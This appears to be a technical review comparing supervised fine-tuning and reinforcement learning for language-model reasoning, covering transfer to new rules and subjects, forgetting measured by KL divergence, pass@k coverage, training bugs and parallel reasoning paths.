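Every run started from the same SFT checkpoint and continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. During RL, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after reading the result. The last two rows of the table come from tests that kept the rules but changed what the model saw. All figures are percentages, and those for navigation under the new rule are percentages of correct steps.

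| | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new rule, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, new rule, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new rule, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new rule, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

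RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. On the image version of the card game, SFT couldn't match RL even under the rule it was trained on, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this.

Under the changed rules, most of the gap between the methods comes from SFT's losses, since RL gained only 3 to 11 points. SFT's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model had probably stopped using relative directions. A model that always writes a compass direction gets almost every step wrong, even if it can still follow the route. Its training examples all used one rule, so it could ignore the rule in the prompt and still match them. But the RL model also trained on only one rule and didn't collapse, so training on a single rule can't fully explain SFT's fall.

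RL's gain on the card game also depended on the chance to revise. Accuracy under the new rule rose by only 0.48 points with one check per problem, compared with 5.99 points with ten. Part of what transferred may therefore have been the habit of using feedback.

Chu and colleagues found that RL still needed SFT first on the text version of the game. When they applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. Parallel reasoners may face a similar problem, because their cold start has to be long enough to teach the markers but short enough to leave the model flexible.

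### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a larger change than a new rule, from mathematics to other subjects. They first compared over 20 openly released reasoning models and found that those trained with RL transferred better than those trained with SFT. The models also differed in their data and starting points, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment.

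Qwen3-14B-Base was trained with each method on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT version learned from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, and the RL version used GRPO with a reward for right answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four tests of each kind.

| | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
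| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both methods seem to transfer to other reasoning tasks, but nearly all of SFT's gain comes from ACPBench, a set of planning problems on which the base model scored only 10.7%. Without ACPBench, SFT raises the average score by less than one point, while RL raises it by more than nine. SFT also lowered the score on LiveCodeBench from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

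Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains over the base model, written $\Delta R$, and then calculate

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100.$$

A model that improves by 50% in mathematics and by 10% elsewhere scores 20 on the index. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index is −41 for SFT and +29 for RL. For other reasoning tasks, the index calculated from the published scores is about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, although the paper reports 68.6 and 79.6. The calculated values are close because both methods multiplied the very low ACPBench score by about six. The index can also grow very large when the gain in mathematics is small. Another SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored 741.5 after only a slight gain. The averages are therefore a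 better guide here than the index.

SFT and reinforcement learning differ most clearly on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. Some of SFT's decline on these tasks may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than lost ability. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after SFT. Guessing yes or no would score much higher, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

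The outputs show how this could happen. Both models were asked for an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. In the SFT model's response, 158 tokens had shifted in rank compared with the base model's predictions, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning. The RL model's response had 14 shifted tokens, most of them relevant to the request.

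### Staying close to the starting model

One explanation for these results is that on-policy training only shifts probability among answers the model was already fairly likely to produce. SFT on another model's text can move the model further from its starting point, which may weaken its other abilities.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and RL cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of models per task at different settings, and compared SFT and RL models that did equally well on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all their accuracy on unrelated tests, while the SFT models lost more as they improved on the new task. A robot-control model showed the same pattern. The RL runs had no penalty for drifting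 from the original model, so such a penalty can't explain why they forgot less.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on questions $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

In an experiment that needed little compute, a small network had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as a handwritten one. For an image of a 4, both "4" and "8" were correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and its accuracy on that task showed how much it forgot. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and RL models fell on the same curve. The size of the parameter changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

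The task also shows why RL tends to stay close to the starting network. Suppose that network gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". Of all fully accurate distributions, this one has the smallest divergence from the starting network, about 0.9. SFT on labels that are always "8" is equally accurate but has a divergence of 2.3. Unlike the formula above, both figures average over the new answers, a version that predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully accurate solution.

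If closeness is what matters, SFT on suitable examples should do as well as RL. On the digit task, SFT on labels calculated to be always right and least divergent caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL.

Another experiment tested whether RL preserves earlier abilities because it lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do. A version of RL that only raised the probability of right answers preserved those abilities about as well as GRPO. Adding wrong answers to training on fixed examples made little difference. The benefit therefore comes from on-policy data. Self-distillation should provide some of the same benefit, but less if a team samples the trajectories once instead of refreshing them throughout training.

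Huan and colleagues' models fit this account. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the RL model diverged from the base model by 0.019, while the SFT model trained without long reasoning diverged by 0.283.

This is hard to apply to parallel trajectories for two reasons. First, an untrained model would almost never write the markers, so learning them raises the divergence by design. Nobody knows whether a change confined mostly to markers does as much harm as a change to the reasoning itself. Second, RL stays close to the model it starts from, which after a cold start is the SFT model. It should preserve what the cold start left intact, but it won't necessarily restore what was lost. Hou and colleagues cite work in which RL did recover abilities lost in SFT, but RL did not recover them in Chu and colleagues' overtrained checkpoint.

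### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues object that earlier comparisons gave SFT less data. If RL samples eight rollouts per question and SFT uses one solution for each of the same questions, SFT uses an eighth as much text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and common sense. Average accuracy was 33.8% for the base model and 43.8% for the RL model.

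| Source of the SFT examples | One right solution per question | As many examples as RL had rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7% | 44.4% |

With about 138,000 examples, SFT on the RL-trained model's text matched RL, and the mixture scored slightly higher. About 98,000 of these examples had wrong final answers, and including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

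Variety seems to have mattered more than extra updates. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of solutions until the computation was about the same, accuracy outside mathematics was lower. They had a model label the mathematical methods in each solution, such as the pigeonhole principle or generating functions, and found that larger sets covered more of the rare ones. Without the rare methods in training, the number of right answers on MMLU-Pro that used them fell from 108 to 40. (MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question.)

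Coverage is also the deciding factor in their theoretical analysis. For a one-layer model and questions with a large number $K$ of valid methods, they prove that SFT transfers to methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples, and does poorly on those that make up less than $1/K$. RL transfers to all $K$ methods because, in this model, it learns them equally. In practice, RL may not learn every method equally. After RL, the reproduced Parallel-R1 often wrote two nearly identical paths.

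The claim that SFT can generalise better than RL needs some qualification. The winning mixture took 90% of its examples from an RL-trained model, so it still depended on RL. Its 0.6-point lead is also about as large as the uncertainty in the difference, and each model was trained only once. When all the examples came from the stronger model, SFT stayed 7.1 points behind RL even with equal data. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, that gap was 2.8 points, and the best mixture matched RL.

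Answer format also complicates these scores. The SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give around 10%, so most of its responses must have lacked an answer that the test program could read. Without MMLU-Pro and a closely related test, its average is 3.0 points behind RL's instead of 8.9. The model trained on a mixture with 30% of its examples from Qwen3-14B is then 0.2 points behind instead of 3.7.

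A model that gives an unreadable answer has still failed, but a short reminder of the format might fix that, whereas restoring lost knowledge would need more training. The distinction matters for parallel reasoners because their format is new and an ordinary test program may not be written to handle it.

### Training length, data quality and the starting model

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues more broadly that transfer depends on training conditions. In its experiments, accuracy outside the training subject first fell during SFT and then recovered. A team that stopped training at the low point would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise, when the model only needed more training.

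Poor examples also hurt transfer, while long chains of thought led to gains in several subjects, even when they came from Countdown. That game is very close to the one Chu and colleagues used, so the task alone can't explain why their SFT models transferred so badly. Stronger base models learned procedures they could use elsewhere, while weaker ones mostly copied the wordiness of the examples.

Longer training doesn't always help, though. Yu and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern, with accuracy on unfamiliar problems rising and then falling, and suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference. They also cite work in which SFT on chains of thought with varied prompts generalised better than RL. Varied prompts would address one likely weakness of the card-game experiment, where a model could succeed in training without reading the rule.

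The best amount of SFT also depends on whether RL follows. Yu and colleagues report that a model trained with SFT alone often benefits from several passes through the examples, but earlier checkpoints tend to be better starting points for RL. They also report that, among models that read images, SFT before RL helped weak models and could harm strong ones. NPR's two starting models showed much the same pattern.

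### Software bugs in the SFT baselines

Several papers reported that training on a teacher's solutions and the model's own rollouts in the same stage beats the usual sequence of SFT and then RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* found that software bugs explain some of these gains, as Yu and colleagues' survey notes.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too big for a GPU's memory, DeepSpeed processes it in pieces and adds up the adjustments before changing the model. With certain memory-saving settings, it passed on only the adjustments from the first piece, so the rest of the batch had no effect. The bug entered the library in September 2024 and affected several training frameworks built on it.

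The smaller bug was that some frameworks averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, although the pieces contained different numbers of tokens. This gives too much weight to tokens in short examples. If one piece has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, the correct average is about 0.59, but this method gives 1.0.

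Fixing both bugs raised the average score of SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%, and 5.1 of those 5.7 points came from the DeepSpeed fix. SFT in a separate framework without the bugs scored 53.8%, which supports the diagnosis. The mixed methods ran on software that didn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the scores of the SFT models they were compared with.

The next table gives the corrected results in percent. SRFT is the mixed method with the highest averages, and its figures come from its own developers.

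| | Six mathematics tests | Three tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

The standard sequence, SFT followed by RL, is clearly ahead in mathematics, but SRFT is still ahead outside it. The correction therefore doesn't show that the standard sequence transfers best.

Adding RL raised accuracy outside mathematics by 7.5 points, which is consistent with RL helping transfer. About 70% of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where the SFT model scored 24.6%, no better than guessing among four options. The experiment has no model trained with RL alone, so we can't tell from it whether RL without SFT would transfer better than SFT followed by RL.

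Hou and colleagues trained their SFT models with Llama-Factory, one of the frameworks that had the averaging bug. If their version still had it, their SFT scores are probably slightly too low. Their memory settings don't trigger the DeepSpeed bug.

### Which comparisons are fair

No experiment here holds everything equal, and they differ in what they leave out.

| | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
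| Card game and navigation | Starting checkpoint, task, compute | Who wrote the training text |
| Mathematics to other subjects | Base model, questions | Who wrote the training text, amount of text |
| Forgetting in language models | Starting model, questions, accuracy on the new task | Who wrote the training text |
| SFT with RL's number of rollouts | Base model, questions, number of examples, computation for updates | Cost of the RL run that supplied the best examples |
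| SFT after the bug fixes | Base model, questions | Total training, since RL came on top of SFT |

Hou and colleagues' experiment is the fairest test of SFT and RL because it gives both the same base model, questions and number of examples. The two methods transferred equally well when the examples came from an RL-trained version of the same model, but RL transferred better when they came from a stronger model. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the examples, and found that forgetting also depended on the examples.

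The slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" is therefore too broad. It is more accurate to say that a model keeps and extends its other abilities better when it trains on varied text that resembles its own output. RL produces such text automatically, while SFT needs someone to supply it, often from an earlier RL run. The slogan is still a reasonable warning for a developer who has only another model's solutions to train on, especially if the examples all follow one rule or the model being trained is already strong.

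NPR's strong starting model lost 20 points on ZebraLogic after SFT on Multiverse's examples but only about 4 after SFT on self-distilled ones. For parallel reasoners, this supports Zheng and colleagues' criticism of SFT on a teacher's rewritten chains more than their case against SFT in general. A proper test would train one model on parallel trajectories with each method, using the same questions and number of examples, and then evaluate it on changed rules and on everyday tasks such as writing an email. It should also record whether the model still splits its reasoning in sensible places, which accuracy doesn't measure.

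## Which method solves problems the model could not solve before

A problem can be hard for a trained model because it is unfamiliar or because it is a much harder version of something familiar. Writing an email is unfamiliar to a model trained on mathematics, but the base model could already do it, so the concern is that training damages that ability. A very hard competition problem resembles the training problems, but the model may never have solved one like it. A method that preserves the base model's abilities won't necessarily help the model solve these harder problems.

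RL seems less able than SFT on a teacher's examples to help a model solve problems it could not solve before, because RL can only reinforce solutions that the model finds for itself. Several recent experiments, mostly with sequential reasoning, suggest that the comparison is less simple.

### When every rollout fails

If all $G$ rollouts for a question fail, GRPO gives every one of them an advantage of zero, and the part of the update that depends on reward disappears:

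$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) = 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the parameter change that would make rollout $o_i$ more likely, and here the change for every rollout has a weight of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call a group like this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

If one rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$.

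| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Training returns to each problem several times, which helps a little. In its last stage, Parallel-R1 generates about 69 rollouts per DAPO problem, assuming they are spread evenly. A problem with a 1% success rate would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in those rollouts, and a problem with a 0.1% success rate would have about a 7% chance.

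These figures assume a fixed success rate, but practice on easier problems can raise it. A rare success also gets a large weight in training. If one rollout in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong one. How many new problems RL can teach the model to solve therefore depends largely on whether learning from solvable problems transfers to the others.

A format bonus can make matters worse. The reward in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* adds its bonuses to wrong answers as well as right ones. If every rollout is wrong but only some contain a parallel block, the updates that use the bonus train the model to write parallel blocks without teaching it how to solve the problem.

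### Finding solutions or making them more likely

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that RL rarely enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

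A made-up example shows how RL can raise pass@1 but lower the success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves A and solves B about 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the RL model averages only 50%.

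On Minerva Math, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. Raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

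A 7B model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL mostly makes existing ones more likely.

The coverage result is strong because it holds across several model families and six RL algorithms. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the base model already contains all the RL model's reasoning. The base model assigned high probability to the RL model's text, but this was tested on only two AIME24 problems. The distillation result shows that SFT can teach a small model solutions that RL on that model didn't find, but those solutions still depended on DeepSeek-R1's own RL.

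### Objections to counting hundreds of attempts

A right answer in one of a thousand attempts may be luck. An AIME question has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the AIME24 problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution in five of the base model's six clear cases and in four of the RL model's six. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

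A more serious objection concerns the choice of problems. In a blog post accompanying their paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that RL appears only to rerank existing solutions when the base model already has a decent pass@k. If a base model can solve 95% of a test within 1,000 attempts, few problems remain that could show whether RL adds anything new.

ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual, is the best-known counterexample. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that this training let the model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL could eventually overtake the base model.

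Newer results suggest that each side is right about different problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@1024. Most often, especially in mathematics, they found the same outcome as Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task the base model seldom solved, RL raised pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0% and pass@1 by 6.1 points to 9.9%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues see this as consistent with ProRL, whose gains also tended to appear on tasks where the base model initially did poorly.

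The change in coverage also depended on the training problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics problems reversed its direction on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

### New strategies or rare ones

Higher coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both gains and losses with a simplified model in which RL never adds any. The model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training settles on a set $S$ of strategies that have the most support from related training problems, and the chance of choosing one that works on a new problem becomes

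$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability and $M$ is the set of strategies that work.

Suppose the base model uses strategy A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%, and that reinforcement learning keeps only B and C. Their shares become 80% and 20%. The chance of solving a problem that needs C rises from 2% to 20%, but a problem that needs A becomes unsolvable. SFT instead makes the strategies in the demonstrations more likely, regardless of how often the base model used them, so its success depends on which strategies the teacher used.

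The researchers had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL attempts used binary search, which is much faster.

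Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these strategies are new. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using a task in which they could check every step. A small model, trained from scratch, learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems.

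The researchers then compared RL (GRPO) with SFT on the model's own successful rollouts, a form of self-distillation with no teacher, using the same prompts for both. SFT improved faster at first but levelled off, while RL kept improving, and its advantage was largest on the hardest problems. Before training, the model solved none of the problems at the two highest levels in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

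The model trained with RL learned to combine steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and to apply two independent rules at once. The model trained with SFT also produced shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

The reason lies in what each method does with failed attempts. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and some feature, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO's push towards that feature is proportional to

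$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, and a shortcut appears in one success and five failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 5/6, or about −0.33, so RL discourages it. SFT discards the failures, so it still copies the shortcut from the one success that contains it.

This is good evidence that RL can do more than self-distillation on the same problems. But the untrained model already knew every rule, and the token limit made the hard problems impossible. RL taught it to compress a procedure it already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, and some of the shortcuts carried over to a pattern that training had never required.

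### Combining skills learned separately

A model may have every skill a problem requires and still fail to combine them. The January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues) uses this distinction to reconcile the conflicting results, suggesting that RL extends what a model can do only if SFT has first supplied the basic skills. The controlled evidence comes from two earlier papers.

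In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues invented biographies and asked questions that combined a fact given in the prompt with one learned in training, such as what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. They trained one 1.5B model separately on recalling facts and on reading them from the prompt, and another on the combined questions, with worked solutions in both cases. The table gives percentage accuracy on combined questions before any RL.

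| SFT on | Chains of relations seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

SFT on the combined questions generalised fairly well to new chains, and badly only when a relation itself was unfamiliar. RL on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the skills separately, but barely improved models that had similar accuracy after SFT on a few combined questions.

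After SFT on separate skills, the RL model also stayed well ahead under repeated sampling, even at pass@512. After SFT on the combined questions, the model without RL caught up within about 32 attempts. The researchers also tried giving the separate-skills model more SFT instead of RL, using the same combined questions. This model did best on familiar chains, but the RL model was more than twice as accurate on unfamiliar relations.

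Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with functions that transform strings. If $f$ reverses a string and $g$ writes it twice, then $g(f(\text{ab}))$ is "baba". After RL, a model that already knew the individual functions could apply unseen combinations of them, including some with more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. RL on single functions didn't either, so the RL problems had to require combining functions.

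Other experiments support that last condition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that it also held for problems about data structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills improved those skills, but not accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most OMEGA settings that required a new strategy. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4B model on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, and the model's accuracy on chains of three rose from 40.3% to 69.4%.

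Studies disagree about the other condition. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL on chains of three to five algebra problems. RL helped a lot if the earlier SFT had included some chains of two, but not at all if SFT had covered only single problems. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, because their model had seen no combinations before RL.

Zero-advantage groups may explain the difference. A model that knows two functions might sometimes combine them correctly by chance, which gives RL something to reinforce. It is much less likely to solve a chain of three to five problems by chance. Cheng, Yin and colleagues' model already answered about a quarter of the hardest questions after learning the skills separately, so many of its groups would have contained a success. In these experiments RL builds on occasional successes, so whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how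 rare those successes were.

### Giving the model a foothold

If a problem is so hard that the model never solves it, a developer can add easier problems or supply part or all of a solution.

A curriculum starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as the model improves. It needs no teacher, but it works only if what the model learns from easier problems carries over to harder ones. Cai and colleagues combine a curriculum with a little SFT. In each of three rounds, they sample up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and run GRPO on problems chosen to suit its new level.

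Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The number of unsolved problems, summed over the five models, fell from 538 to 350. After training, the models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must also have failed 38 problems that they could solve before.

The experiment didn't test the teacher's examples and the curriculum separately, so it can't show which one helped. Ordinary RL also beat the full method on several tests with Qwen3-8B. The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME24 problems on a single attempt, whereas Lian and colleagues measured 76.0% for a model of that name. The testing conditions probably cut off or rejected many answers. If so, some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required form.

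Giving the model part of a solution helps more directly. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes all ten about 0.6% of the time, so only about 5% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the prompt supplies the first seven steps, the model finishes the last three 21.6% of the time, and about 86% of groups contain a success. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work on reverse curricula, in which the model starts with the later parts of a solution and can then learn to start from earlier and earlier points. This requires written solutions, not just answers, and the model must be able to continue from the steps it is given.

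Whole teacher solutions can be added to RL training. When one correct teacher solution joins seven failed rollouts, GRPO's formula gives it the full advantage of +2.65. Yu and colleagues describe other methods that use SFT on problems where every rollout fails and RL on problems the model can solve. TRAPO, also in their survey, applies SFT to the opening of an expert's solution and RL to the model's continuation.

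These mixed methods use SFT where RL has nothing to learn from, which seems sensible. But a good average score doesn't by itself show that they solve new problems, and bugs in earlier SFT baselines exaggerated the advantage of some of them. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of their pass@k with that of ordinary SFT followed by RL, on problems the starting model failed.

### What parallel paths change

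Parallel trajectories give each rollout several chances to solve a problem. If a path succeeds 1% of the time, a rollout with four independent paths includes a success 3.9% of the time. Over eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 7.7% with one path per rollout and 27.5% with four, as long as the merge always selects the right path. If it does so only half the time, the chance with four paths is about 15%. If the four paths are identical, the chance stays at 7.7%.

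Parallel trajectories don't produce successes that ordinary sampling couldn't, because 32 separate rollouts would also include at least one success 27.5% of the time. Separate rollouts also give clearer feedback, since GRPO would reward only the successful rollout, whereas the three failed paths in a parallel trajectory share the successful path's reward. Parallel training can add practice at merging paths, and the resulting model may finish sooner than a sequential model that tries four approaches one after another.

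Dividing a problem into subtasks helps the model solve problems it could not solve before only if working on shorter, separate tasks makes it more accurate at each one. The division doesn't give the model extra attempts at the answer, because every subtask still has to be right.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the string-function experiments to forms such as $f_7(f_{11}(x), f_3(x))$, where a third function combines two independent results. This is the same structure as a split followed by a merge, and RL after SFT improved accuracy at several depths of nesting. This suggests that RL could teach a model to combine the results of separate paths, although the experiment didn't test separately written paths.

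*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* provides the most direct evidence. It compared three RL-trained models on AIME25, with up to 256 complete solutions per problem. All figures are percentages.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential RL | 16.0 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| Reproduced Parallel-R1 | 18.3 | 38.5 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| With the diversity bonus | 18.5 | 40.2 | 49.2 | 57.0 |

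The reproduced Parallel-R1 starts ahead of sequential RL and ends 5.1 points behind, or about one and a half problems. We would expect this if its paths mostly repeat one another. The bonus for different openings removes the deficit, but the final lead over sequential RL is only a third of a problem. Increasing the number of paths from two to four didn't clearly help either. It raised pass@16 by 1.0 point on AIME25 and 0.5 on AMC23, lowered it by 2.0 on AIME24, and lowered pass@1 on all three.

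So far, learned parallel paths have not made many more problems solvable than ordinary RL has. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so we can't tell whether any of the three solves problems that the starting model couldn't solve in 256 attempts.

It doesn't settle the choice between SFT and RL for parallel reasoning either, because its SFT model trained on grade-school problems and its RL models on competition problems, as in the original Parallel-R1 experiment. APR, ThreadWeaver and NPR all apply RL after SFT, but none compares this with an equal amount of further SFT on the same hard problems. NPR comes closest, because it uses the same 8,000 problems in every stage. But its RL model had extra training, and its average scores don't separate problems that became solvable from those the model already solved occasionally.
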